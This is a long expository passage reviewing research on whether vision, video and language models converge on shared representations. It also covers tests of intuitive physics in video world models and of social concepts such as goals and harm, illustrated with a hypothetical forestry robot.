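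"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compares two layouts of colours with human perception. The first was made by counting which pixel colours occur within four pixels of each other in small photographs, then placing colours that often occur together close to each other. The second came from language models' representations of 20 colour words. Both roughly matched the standard layout of colours by how similar they look to people. The language models had learned much of the structure of colour from text, as people blind from birth seem to learn it from language.

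Huh and colleagues limit their claim to systems that must do well at many tasks, because a narrow system may rely on shortcuts. The claim doesn't cover a drone that only has to avoid tall rigid things. They also point out that AI researchers often try to imitate human abilities, which could make networks' representations more human-like even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

### Adding motion

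*Dynamic Reflections* (Zhu, Han and colleagues, 2025) is more relevant to perception-trained systems, and it tested 121 vision and language models. The main test used 1,024 YouTube clips of about ten seconds, each captioned in English by ten people. With one frame and one caption per clip, image models scored below 0.22, in line with the earlier results. VideoMAEv2, a network that learns by filling in hidden blocks of video, scored highest.

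Whether this is evidence about learning without labels depends on which version of VideoMAEv2 Zhu and colleagues used. Some versions were trained further on clips that people had labelled by action, which would have given the network human categories directly. They list a version tuned on the labelled Kinetics-710 clips separately and used it only to compare video models with one another, so the top scorer was most likely the version trained without labels. VideoMAEv2 learns by reconstructing pixels, so good agreement with text does not seem to require latent prediction. Generative video models, however, agreed only weakly with text.

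The scores rose sharply when Zhu and colleagues gave the systems more to work with at test time. They fitted the formula

score = S − C₁ f^(−α) − C₂ c^(−β)

where f is the number of frames and c the number of captions. S is the score that the pair of systems would approach with unlimited frames and captions. For VideoMAEv2 they found S ≈ 0.41, C₁ = 0.15, C₂ = 0.13, α = 0.75 and β = 1.30. The formula then gives 0.13 for one frame and one caption, 0.26 for 16 frames and one caption, and 0.38 for 16 frames and ten captions. So part of the low agreement in the earlier work came from the tests, which described each scene too thinly.

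The same fit for DINOv2, an image model that also learned without labels, levels off at 0.37. DINOv2 sees only still pictures but reaches most of the best video model's score, which suggests that the agreement depends mostly on what is in a scene and much less on what happens there. Among video models trained without text, those that agreed more with text also did better at recognising actions, judging depth and tracking objects with boxes, but agreement was barely related to how well they tracked single points.

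### Correcting for luck

Two unrelated networks can score well above zero on CKA, and this false similarity grows with network size. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, attribute it to two causes. First, when there are many numbers per item and few items, the similarity tables of unrelated networks overlap by chance. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks of 24 layers each give 576 comparisons, and the highest of 576 chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of 36.

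Their remedy is to measure the luck and subtract it:

1. Compute the score s with the correct pairing of images and captions.
2. Shuffle the captions, so that images get the wrong ones, and compute the score again. Repeat this, for example 200 times.
3. Find the threshold τ that only about 5% of these scores exceed.
4. Report (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

If the reported score is the highest across all layers, the score for each shuffle must also be the highest across all layers. With a threshold of 0.40, a raw score of 0.50 falls to 0.17 after correction.

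Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the same Wikipedia images. Calibration lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between ability and the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks come to agree on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart things are, and named this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

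The same pattern held for video. The main test used VideoMAE networks already trained on labelled actions, but versions without that training followed the same trend. Small video networks agreed poorly with text however good the language model was, so the agreement must depend partly on the video network.

### Making the collection larger

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept the 1,024 Wikipedia images as the starting points but let each system pick neighbours from larger and larger collections. As the collection grew from about a thousand items to fifteen million, the score for DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with k = 1.

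In a small collection, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be the only other car, so the vision model and the language model both pick it. In a collection of millions, the vision model finds another car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Both choices are sensible, but they differ. Most of the matches the models still shared at the largest scales were near-duplicates that the clean-up had missed.

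A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times the chance level, which for 15 million items is below one in a million. Koepke and colleagues answer that identical representations would agree at every scale, so beating chance doesn't show that representations are identical. Their better argument is that two language models, or two vision models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged collections. Networks can therefore agree on fine detail, but those that learned from different kinds of data mostly don't.

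When k grew with the collection, so that it always covered the nearest 1% of items, the agreement between vision and text held steady. So the systems share broad categories. A test of VideoMAEv2 on 100,000 captioned video clips gave the same two results, and so did a test with sound recordings. Better language models had tended to agree more with the vision model, but newer models that did well on reasoning tests no longer showed this gain.

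Short captions may account for some of the disagreement between vision and language models, since a ten-word caption leaves out most of a picture. To test this, Koepke and colleagues wrote captions of up to 500 words for photographs in ImageNet. Agreement improved up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words and then stopped, well short of the agreement between two vision models. When they kept only the three strongest directions of variation in each representation, the two systems' rankings of the distances between pictures had a correlation of 0.75. Including all the finer structure lowered it to 0.55. The finer structure was consistent within each kind of model, so it was not noise, but the two kinds arranged it differently.

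### Why the measures disagree

These studies examined much the same models but reached different conclusions. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, October 2026) traces the conflict largely to the choice of test. Some tests are strictly harder to pass than others. If two systems agree on every distance, they also rank all pairs of items in the same order, and if they rank all pairs in the same order, they pick the same neighbours. Neither implication holds in reverse. Shi and colleagues arrange the tests by strength in a lattice. The Platonic claim is about agreement on all distances, at the top, but its main evidence comes from shared neighbours, near the bottom.

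Two learners can agree on the order of distances between items but differ in the distances themselves because their training tasks differ. Shi and colleagues prove this for two contrastive tasks in a simplified world. A squared distance D in one learner becomes 2(1 − e^(−D/2t)) in the other, where t is a setting called the temperature. At t = 0.5, squared distances of 1, 2 and 4 become 1.26, 1.73 and 1.96. Every item keeps its neighbours, so the neighbour score is 1, but CKA falls below 1. Real vision and language models differ by more than this. Allowing for such a curved relationship between their distances explained almost nothing more than a straight-line fit did.

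Scores fall on large collections at least partly because the test becomes far stricter. Ten neighbours are the nearest 1% of a collection of 1,024, but the nearest one in 1.5 million of a collection of 15 million. Shi and colleagues measured how fast scores drop as collections grow from 256 to 16,384 photographs. Each doubling lowered the scores of paired vision and language models by about a third, of paired vision models by about 14%, and of paired language models that differed only in their random starting point by about 1%. A stricter test therefore barely lowers the scores of systems that share their fine structure. The finding of Koepke and colleagues still holds in a milder form. Vision and language models agree on broad kinds and less and less on finer distinctions, with no particular collection size at which agreement ends.

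On CKA, Shi and colleagues disagree more sharply with the Aristotelian view. The chance level of CKA for one pair of layers is

√(d₁ d₂) / (n − 1)

where d₁ and d₂ are the effective numbers of directions in which the two layers vary. For 1,024 items it is about 0.10 if both are 100, and 0.49 if both are 500. When researchers calibrate the best score over all layers, the threshold ends up near the highest chance level of any pair of layers, although the best score may come from a pair with a much lower one. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, this calibration turned a rise in agreement with size (a correlation of 0.68) into a fall (−0.85). When they compared only middle layers, or only last layers, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any of four model families.

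That reopens the question of whether networks also converge on distances, but doesn't settle it. The LLaMA-1 result is based on three model sizes. In another model family, normalising the numbers differently before comparing them reversed the trend at the middle layers. The trend is too fragile to support a judgement about a new system.

### A language model is a poor stand-in for a person

If a video system scored 0.4 against a language model, we would know that the two group scenes somewhat alike, but a language model's similarities differ from people's. Zhu and colleagues gave language models captions such as "A red circle appears after a blue circle". The closest caption was usually the one with the colours swapped, which reverses the order of events. A caption that described the same events using "before", such as "A blue circle appears before a red circle", came no closer than one that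 reversed them. At least in the layers they examined, the language models mostly matched words, so a video system that got the order right would score lower for it.

In *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, He, Trott and Khosla (2025) tested whether the match between vision and language models is related to human preferences. They took 1,000 written prompts, each with two computer-generated pictures, one of which a person had preferred. They measured the match by how well a linear formula could predict a vision model's representation of the pictures from a language model's representation of the prompts, and the reverse. For every pair of models they tried, the match was better for the preferred pictures. In ordinary photographs, turning the picture grey made no real difference to the match, but removing the foreground objects lowered it a great deal.

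The second result is good evidence that vision and language models share information about the contents of a scene rather than its surface look. The result about preferences is weaker evidence about people. A generated picture with a mangled hand would put off a viewer and might also confuse a vision model, so the viewer's preference and the model's response could be correlated without any shared idea of what the prompt meant.

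### Picking the odd one out

The direct way to learn how people group things is to ask them. Martin Hebart and colleagues built the THINGS collection, which has photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. A participant sees three of them and picks the odd one out. With an oak, a beech and a flagpole, most people would pick the flagpole. The third object sets the context, so the choice shows which properties matter to people without anyone having to name them. The objects can be combined into just over a billion sets of three. Hebart and colleagues collected 4.7 million judgements, less than half a percent of that number, and used them to fit a model that describes each object by a few dozen properties, such as being an animal, being made of metal or being food. The model then predicts people's choices for the sets that nobody judged.

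Researchers can give a network the same test without extra training. They compute the similarity of each of the three pairs and count the object left out of the most similar pair as the network's choice. Random guessing would match 33% of people's judgements. Because people don't always agree with one another, the highest possible score is about 67%, which is what always giving the most common answer would achieve.

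Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues tested many image networks this way in 2023, and all of them fell well short of that ceiling. Size and architecture made almost no difference, but the training data and task mattered more. Among networks trained without labels, those that learned to recognise two altered versions of one photograph came closer to people than those that learned to solve jigsaws or guess how far a photograph had been rotated. The networks did well on food and animals and badly on objects related to royalty or sport. This makes sense, because food and animals can be grouped by appearance, while a crown and a throne belong together because of what people do with them, which cameras record little of.

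Muttenthaler and colleagues also used some of the human judgements to fit a linear adjustment to the networks' representations, and this improved the match on other sets of judgements as well. So the networks often contained the distinctions that people make but gave them the wrong weight. This is encouraging for video systems, but the tests used image networks and still photographs, so they can't show whether a system groups events as people do.

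Whether networks that resemble each other also resemble people is a separate question that bears directly on the natural abstraction hypothesis. Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, broke down the similarities between objects in 162 vision models into small sets of dimensions and counted how often each dimension recurred in other models. The dimensions that recurred in many models were easier for people to interpret and depended more on what a picture showed. Models with more of these common dimensions were better at predicting both human similarity judgements and activity in a late stage of the macaque visual system.

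That is some of the best evidence so far that networks converge on the properties people use. Differences in architecture, training task, training data, size or performance did not explain which dimensions became common, so the common dimensions don't look like an accident of one popular design. But all of these are vision models, so the objection about cameras still applies, and comparing them cannot separate the influence of the world from that of the photographers.

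### Running the test on a particular system

A company might want to know whether the video network in its forestry robot groups plants the way foresters do. The studies above suggest the following procedure.

1. Choose items from the robot's own work, including hard cases: saplings next to shrubs, dead trunks next to posts, the same oak in summer and in winter. Remove near-duplicate frames, because any two systems will match those.
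2. Measure agreement at several scales. With 10,000 scenes, use the nearest 1,000, 100 and 10 neighbours, for which the chance levels are 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. A score that holds up at 1,000 and collapses at 10 means that the network separates forest from road but has its own way of sorting trees. Comparing it with a score from a study that used 1,024 items only makes sense at the same fraction, about 1%.
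3. Decide in advance which layer to use, or choose it with one set of scenes and report the score on another. Then shuffle the pairing to find out how much of the score is luck.
4. Run the same test on an untrained copy of the network, with its random starting numbers. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found that untrained language models had a CKA of 0.864 with one another, against 0.612 for trained ones. Shuffling can't catch this error. Even random processing tends to turn similar inputs into similar outputs, so two untrained networks can agree on real items without having learned anything.
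5. Collect odd-one-out judgements from foresters, some on broad distinctions (oak, beech, lorry) and some on fine ones (oak, beech, hornbeam). Give many of the triplets to several foresters, to learn how far they agree among themselves.

The last step, adjusting for the best possible score, can change the conclusion. Suppose the network picks the same odd one out as a forester 48% of the time, on both broad and fine triplets. If the best possible score on the broad triplets is 80%, the network has covered (48 − 33) / (80 − 33), or about a third, of the distance from guessing to the ceiling. If foresters often disagree about the fine triplets and the ceiling there is 55%, the same 48% covers about two-thirds of the distance. The network is therefore further from people on the broad distinctions, even though its raw scores are equal. With 10,000 triplets of each kind, the sampling error on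 each score is about half a percentage point, which is too small to explain a gap of this size.

A high score alone does not show that the network is right about the scenes. Usama and Chang found that language models resembled one another more on problems that most of them got wrong (a CKA of 0.897) than on those that most of them solved (0.830), although the reverse was true for mathematics problems. The company would therefore benefit from reading the triplets on which the network and the foresters disagree. If the network keeps pairing an oak with a lorry because both stand in low evening sun, the company can vary the lighting in the next batch of scenes.

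## Testing for concepts of objects, motion and cause

A video network can group pictures correctly without any idea of how things behave. It might pair an oak with a beech in every photograph, as a forester would, and still predict that the oak will be gone once a lorry has driven past it. If people and perception-trained systems share any concepts, they should share those that involve how things behave, such as "solid object" or "support". Nearly every video contains solid objects, and the natural and convergent views of abstraction both predict that a capable learner will form that concept. Failing a test of these concepts is therefore strong evidence that a system doesn't share human concepts, but passing is little evidence that it shares concepts such as "promise" or "harm".

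### Measuring surprise

Psychologists devised the violation-of-expectation test for infants, who can't answer questions. A baby watches a ball roll behind a screen. Sometimes the ball comes out the other side, and sometimes it never reappears. If babies look longer when it doesn't reappear, researchers conclude that they expected the ball to still exist while hidden. Babies may also look longer at a scene simply because they like how it looks, so researchers usually show them ordinary versions first.

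A video model has no gaze to measure, so researchers use its prediction error, which they call surprise.

1. Make two clips that match in everything except one event. In the possible clip the ball reappears, and in the impossible clip it doesn't.
2. Cut each clip into short overlapping windows, typically of 16 frames.
3. Give the model the first few frames of a window, the context, and have it predict the representation of the remaining frames.
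4. Encode the frames that really came next, and measure how far the prediction was from them. In the notation used for V-JEPA 2's training, the surprise is S = ‖ P(E(context)) − E′(window) ‖₁, counted only over the later frames.
5. Average S over all windows of the clip.
6. Count the pair as correct if the impossible clip has the higher average. Accuracy is the share of correct pairs, and guessing gives 50%.

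Nobody trains the model on this task. Surprise comes from the system's own predictions, so a high score is evidence that the system uses the concept (the fourth level of agreement), unless something simpler than the concept explains the score. The test covers only prediction, and a robot might still ignore the concept when it chooses what to do.

### The first results

In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) ran this test at Meta on V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. They used three sets of clips, two with computer-made scenes (IntPhys and GRASP) and one with films of real objects (InfLevel-lab). V-JEPA found the impossible clip in 98% of the IntPhys pairs, 66% of the GRASP pairs and 62% of the InfLevel-lab pairs.

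VideoMAEv2, which is trained to reconstruct pixels, scored only slightly better than untrained networks. So did Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two multimodal language models, which accept images or video as well as text. These two models answer only in text, so the researchers showed them both clips and asked which one broke the laws of physics. Gemini refused to choose in 10 to 15% of cases, and each refusal counted as an error.

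The 98% score rests on small differences in prediction error. In the IntPhys clips about hidden objects, the average error was about 0.56 for possible events, and the impossible event raised it by about 0.008, or 1.4%. Error varies more than that between ordinary clips because some scenes are harder to predict. The increase is detectable only because the two clips in a pair match in everything else, so any accidental difference between them could also produce it.

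To check for such accidents, Garrido and colleagues tested 20 untrained networks, whose scores could exceed 50% only because of the clips themselves. On IntPhys these networks averaged about 51%. Five trained models, smaller than the one that scored 98%, averaged 86% on object permanence (things go on existing when hidden), 86% on continuity (things don't jump from place to place) and 84% on objects keeping their shape. The clips had a larger effect on GRASP, where untrained networks scored 58% on support, but the trained models scored 98%.

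Familiarity is also an unlikely explanation, since none of the test clips were in the training data and the simulated ones look little like internet video. However, the researchers chose the context length separately for each property to get the best score. With one fixed length for all properties, V-JEPA scored slightly lower but still well above chance.

V-JEPA did well on violations involving one object and badly on those involving two. It was no better than an untrained network on solidity (one object passing through another) or on collisions. Garrido and colleagues suggest that such interactions may be rare in the training videos, or that a system may need to handle objects itself to learn about them. On a private part of IntPhys, V-JEPA matched or beat the people who had judged the same clips. Both did worse when the violation happened behind a screen, where they tended to do badly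 in the same conditions. This is strong evidence that, in simple scenes, V-JEPA predicts hidden objects roughly as people do.

### A harder benchmark

By 2025 the best models scored too highly on IntPhys for it to distinguish between them. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) replaced it with 1,416 realistic clips made in a video-game engine. Objects stay hidden for longer than in the original, and the camera moves in many clips.

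Like its predecessor, IntPhys 2 presents each scene as four clips. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path with or without a brick on it, and either changes course or rolls straight on. Rolling straight on is possible only when the path is clear. A model that merely finds straight rolling easier to predict will get the pair without the brick right and the pair with the brick wrong, scoring 50%. The design cancels out any preference for one kind of motion.

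| System | IntPhys (%) | IntPhys 2, main set (%) | IntPhys 2, held-out set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Cosmos (video generator) | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| People | not given | 96.4 | 92.4 |

The models' scores on the main set are the best of about a dozen runs with different settings, so they somewhat overstate how well the models do. Each model had one run on the held-out set, where V-JEPA 2 was right on 97 of 172 pairs. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in eighteen. People had a harder task than the models, because they rated clips one at a time instead of comparing two. Much stronger multimodal models have appeared since 2025, so the Gemini figure is weak evidence about current ones.

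Cosmos learned to generate pictures, yet it scored 85% on the old test, which weakens the earlier contrast between predicting representations and predicting pixels. The later section on training covers what the training target contributes.

Poor memory might explain much of the drop. V-JEPA handles clips of three or four seconds at a time, so if a ball stays behind a wall for longer, the frames showing it may no longer be in the model's input. *HERA* (2026) starts from the same concern, that good predictions don't show whether a model retains the evidence of an object once it is out of view. A person who loses track of a ball still has the concept of a lasting object, so a failure of memory doesn't show that the concept is missing. Either problem could endanger a worker if a forestry robot lost track of them behind a tree.

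Gains since then have been small. In *Time-JEPA* (2026), a model trained on video together with physical measurements over time scored 57.8% on 2,048 GRASP pairs, 2.2 points above a version trained further on video alone.

### What the error responds to

A more basic worry is that many things besides broken physics make a clip hard to predict, and so raise its prediction error. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) tests this on V-JEPA 2 with a simulated ball that falls towards either a solid platform or a hole. In each setting, the ball either stops at platform height or keeps falling.

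| | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | possible, higher error | impossible, lower error |
| Hole | impossible, higher error | possible, lower error |

Across 256 versions of the scene, V-JEPA 2's average error was higher for the ball that stopped than for the ball that kept falling, whether or not there was anything to stop it. Anyone who tested only the hole would have concluded that the model understands support. Perhaps it has learned that falling things keep falling, and the platform has little effect on its prediction.

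This does not overturn the 98% score on IntPhys, because a model that merely preferred one motion would have scored 50% under its four-clip design. The finding fits with the earlier weakness on solidity. The study covers one family of simulated scenes, so it shows that the error can mislead but not how often.

The researchers also tested whether surprise could identify impossible clips one at a time, as a robot would have to do without a matching clip for comparison. They set a threshold on separate scenes and flagged every clip whose surprise exceeded it as impossible. This method was 53.9% accurate and wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible clips, including every one in which a ball landed on the platform and stopped.

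Appearance also affected the prediction error. In clips of physical interactions, shifting all the colours throughout made the error slightly lower than for the original. Repeating a single frame made it higher, although a clip in which nothing moves should be the easiest to predict. Clips without motion are rare in the training data, so unfamiliarity may be the reason.

Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, tested whether a model's extra error on impossible clips occurs where the violation does. They marked the patches of the picture in which the possible and impossible clips differ, then counted the error only there. A model trained on 472 hours of video from head cameras worn by three small children scored about 80% on continuity using the whole picture, but 54% using only the marked patches. Much of its success came from parts of the scene where nothing impossible was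 happening. A much larger V-JEPA model rose from about 68% to 73% under the same change, so the problem does not affect every model.

Xu and Cai also report that the whole-picture and local measures disagreed on 28.7% of 150 pairs. The figure comes from a small model early in its training, which was right on only 44% of the pairs by one measure and 47% by the other. Results this close to chance will often disagree, so the figure is less damaging than it looks.

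### Predicting the effects of actions

Some world models also take the agent's own action as an input, which allows a simple test of cause and effect. Hristov and colleagues kept the outcome on screen the same but changed the action given to the model, for example to a move in the opposite direction. The error rose in all three models they tested, so the models connected actions with results.

But the error also rose when the researchers changed only colours. In one comparison, they matched a colour change and an action change by how much each altered the pixels. The colour change raised the error about 16 times as much as the action change in one model and 6 times as much in another. The models represent what the agent does, but also many details that people would call irrelevant.

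Planners that use latent-prediction models can do much worse when the scene looks different. Such a planner predicts the representation that each of many action sequences would lead to, then picks the sequence that ends closest to the representation of the goal. In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) tested planners on Push-T, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. A latent-prediction model called LeWorldModel succeeded in 50.8% of attempts with the usual scene, but in only 6% when they changed the colour of the background. With other changes to the colour, size or shape of the agent or the block, it succeeded in between 12% and 26%.

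LeWorldModel learned from one narrow simulated scene where the background colour never varied, so perhaps we shouldn't expect it to treat the colour as irrelevant. A model trained on a million hours of varied video could do better. The test is closer to what matters for safety than a violation-of-expectation score, because the planner acts on whatever the model predicts. It bears on the fourth level and, to a small extent, the fifth. The changes that broke the plans were ordinary ones, not the worst that a search could find.

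Maes and colleagues also found that the model's prediction error was a poor guide to whether a plan would succeed, because the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped.

A theoretical result from the same month is more hopeful. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove that one latent-prediction method recovers the true hidden variables of a world, up to a linear transformation, when those variables follow a bell curve and change from moment to moment by a fixed rule plus random noise. They also prove that no other distribution gives the same guarantee. A ball hitting a platform doesn't obviously meet these conditions, and the tested models are weakest on contact between objects.

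### Rules or remembered examples in video generators

A system that generates video offers a more direct test, since people can watch its output. However, a generated clip of a falling apple is weak evidence that the system has a concept of gravity, because its training data contain many falling objects. The evidence is weaker still if the user's prompt mentions a falling apple, because, as *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out, the model may have taken the outcome from the prompt.

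In 2024, Bingyi Kang and colleagues ruled out these explanations by training video generators from scratch on clips of simple shapes that moved and collided under known physical laws. Given a few opening frames, the generators continued the motion almost perfectly when the speeds and sizes were like those in the training clips. They failed outside that range, even when the researchers trained larger models on more clips.

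Kang and colleagues found that the generators failed by copying the closest training case instead of applying a general rule. Suppose every training clip shows a ball rolling either slowly or fast, and the test clip opens with one at medium speed. A system that has the rule "a rolling ball keeps its speed" will continue at medium speed, while a system that relies on examples will drift towards slow or fast. The generators' matches depended most on colour, then size, then speed, then shape, whereas a person predicting where a ball will go next would give colour the least weight.

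More recent generators produce far more convincing pictures, but objects in them still accelerate at the wrong rate. *WorldBench* (2026) measured the motion in clips from current models, including Cosmos, and found that a thrown ball follows a believable curve but doesn't accelerate downwards at 9.8 metres per second squared. A viewer would hardly notice the error. At 7 metres per second squared, for example, the ball would still trace a parabola, but it would drop 3.5 metres in the first second instead of 4.9. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes generators that capture regularities such as "things fall" without being bound by any physical law.

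The generators may still represent more physics than their videos show. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) ran three generators backwards on real test clips, from finished clip to noise, and trained linear probes on the networks' internal activations to tell possible clips from impossible ones. Averaged over IntPhys and InfLevel, probe accuracy was 81.3% for the best generator and 71.4% for a version of V-JEPA 2. The same kind of probe did no better than chance on the compressed code that the generators take as input, so simple traces in the clips can't account for the result.

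These scores belong to the third level, readable concepts. The generators apparently contain information about which events are possible, but they do not reliably use it, because they still generate videos of impossible events.

How much intuitive physics can be read from a video model depends on the probe. Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, compared V-JEPA, VideoMAE and a generator on IntPhys 2 and a second set of closely matched clips. Their stricter score counts a scene as correct only if both possible clips rank above both impossible ones, so guessing is right one time in six instead of one in two. With a simple linear probe, V-JEPA 2 got 39% of the IntPhys 2 scenes right. With a probe that could follow the order of events, it got 66% and the first VideoMAE got 74%.

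With the stronger probe, the generator scored lower than the other models, which conflicts with the result of Esmati and colleagues. The two teams fed real clips to the generators in different ways, which may partly explain the conflict. A powerful probe can also learn some physics from its own training examples, so high scores are harder to attribute to the model.

### The orbit experiment

Planets move with almost no interference, so they allow a cleaner test of whether a system has found a cause or only a pattern. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the paths of planets. It saw no words and no pictures, and its predictions were very accurate. The researchers then asked whether it had learned why the planets move as they do, that is, Newton's law

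F = G m₁ m₂ / r²

where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

Many formulas fit a few data points, so the formula a learner settles on shows what it was already inclined to believe. Suppose a learner is told that the force is 1 at distance 1 and ¼ at distance 2. If it assumes an inverse-square law, it will predict about 0.11 at distance 3. If it assumes a straight line, it will predict −0.5, which would mean that the sun pushes the planet away. Vafa and colleagues applied this idea by giving the trained network a few examples of forces, having it predict the rest, and searching for the formula that best described its predictions. The formula they found made no physical sense.

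More data does not seem to fix this. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a later study of the same failure, notes that it persisted in a network trained on 20 billion tokens and the same size as GPT-2, an early language model.

The network didn't need to learn about forces, because training penalised only errors in position. Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses decades before Isaac Newton explained them, and a learner that stores the ellipse can predict a planet's position next month without any information about what holds it in orbit. The test could also miss a law that the network has learned in a form that a few new examples don't bring out, though a law that the network can't apply to a closely related problem would be of little use to it.

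A network that fails to learn the law of gravity may still share the everyday concepts that people use. Hardly anyone needs that law to catch a ball, and Newton didn't publish it until 1687. Infants seem to expect hidden objects to persist, and V-JEPA's predictions on simple scenes fit that expectation.

Problems appear in cases unlike those in training. Vafa and colleagues found that models whose guesses were closer to the true laws were also better at learning new tasks that depended on those laws. A forestry company can run a similar check on a robot's world model by leaving tall trees out of the training clips. If the tallest training tree is 20 metres high, a 30-metre pine that starts from the same lean should take about 22% longer to fall, because the time grows with the square root of the height. A model that has learned this rule will predict the longer time, while one that copies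 its nearest training example will predict a time that is too short.

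## Concepts about people, intentions and harm

A forestry robot could predict to a tenth of a second when a pine will hit the ground and still treat the hiker underneath as another obstacle. Its owner needs it to represent that she is a person, that she is heading for the path and that the tree would hurt her. If the trees behind the fence belong to someone who hasn't agreed to have them cut down, the robot should represent that too. Cameras record much more about some of these facts, such as where the hiker is heading, than about others, such as who owns the trees.

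### What a camera records

| Concept | What a camera can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Person | A body, a face, a way of moving | Very little in ordinary cases |
| Reaching for | An arm stretching towards a cup | Whether she wants to drink or to clear the table |
| Helping | A man lifts what a woman failed to lift | Whether he did it for her or wanted the thing himself |
| Harm | A blow, a wound, a cry | Slow injury, lost money, what would have happened otherwise |
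| Promise | Moving lips, a handshake | The words, and the duty they create |
| Consent | A nod, a signature | Whether the person understood and was free to refuse |
| Owner | Someone using a thing and locking it up | The agreement or law that makes it hers |

Suppose a contractor fells an oak with the landowner's permission in one clip and without it in another. If the clips match frame for frame, no learner that has only the clips can tell them apart, however long it trains. Permission leaves traces elsewhere, such as a conversation the day before or an angry phone call the day after. A learner that received the whole week, with sound, would predict a little better if it kept track of permission. V-JEPA 2 learned from clips of about 16 seconds at most, which are too short to link the felling to those events.

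The gain would be small even over a whole week. If 2% of fellings lack permission, knowing which ones do can improve predictions by at most 0.14 bits per felling on average, the entropy of a 2% event. A training task that counts errors everywhere in the picture puts nearly all its weight on other things.

*PsycheMME* (2026), a benchmark of social understanding in video, similarly separates observable cues from their psychological interpretation. It also treats the right response as dependent on consent. A crying stranger, for example, gives the same cues whether or not she wants a hug.

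A system can learn a good deal about injury from video, which often shows blows followed by cries and limping. Harm is harder to recognize, because a surgeon's cut and a mugger's cut may look alike for a moment but differ in what the person agreed to and what would have happened without the cut. Systems that also learned from text do fairly well on clear cases. In *V-DEAL* (2026), six video-language models described the harmful intent of 300 clips, and 1,619 of their 1,800 answers matched the reference description at least in part. Every clip had a harmful intent, so we can't tell from this result whether the models would also see one in a video of the surgeon.

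### Reading goals from movement

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of simple shapes moving about, and the viewers told stories about what the shapes wanted. So people can see intentions in movement alone. If an AI system trained on video and sensory data shares any social concepts with us, the concept of trying to get somewhere should be one of them.

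In *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026) used PHASE, a set of 500 animations in the same style. Two trapezoids move around a room with walls, corners and circles that they may not be strong enough to push. Each has one of 36 possible goals, such as taking a circle to a corner or keeping the other trapezoid away from one. Two hundred people judged 100 of the animations. They correctly identified a trapezoid's goal 78% of the time, and whether the pair were friendly, neutral or hostile 89% of the time.

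The researchers compared people with a program, SIMPLE, that reasons backwards from movement to goal. It guesses the agents' goals, strengths and attitudes to each other, simulates how they would then move, and compares the simulation with the animation:

P(h | s) ∝ P(h) × exp(−β Σₜ ‖sₜ − ŝₜ(h)‖)

Here h is the guess, s is the observed path, ŝ(h) is the simulated path and β is a positive constant. If β is 1 and two guesses start out equally likely but have total errors of 1 and 3, the first ends up with a probability of 88%.

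SIMPLE's answers correlated with people's at 0.82 on goals and 0.78 on relations. Two networks that went straight from the animation to an answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro and SocialGNN, stayed below 0.6, though newer models have since overtaken Gemini 2.5 Pro. SocialGNN, which had trained on labelled PHASE animations, got the relation wrong in every scene where two agents wanted the same circle in different places. The agents in such a tug-of-war move together, which looks like cooperation to a system that relies on motion. Video models such as V-JEPA are weak on contact between objects, so they might well make the same mistake.

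The success of SIMPLE is good evidence about how people might infer goals. It is much weaker evidence about whether a network that only learns to predict would come to represent goals, because the researchers wrote goals and attitudes into the program.

Some social judgements can be made from much simpler information. In *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding*, Qin and Isik (2025) used 250 silent three-second clips of two people, which viewers had rated on questions such as whether the two were facing each other or communicating. They described each clip with 12 numbers giving both people's 3D positions and facing directions. These numbers predicted the ratings almost as well as the positions of all the body joints, which in turn predicted them better than most of the more than 350 vision networks tested. Predictions were much worse without depth information.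 People seem to judge whether two others are interacting largely from where they stand and which way they face, and many networks don't seem to represent this in an easily readable form. Qin and Isik expect judgements of motives and intentions to need more information.

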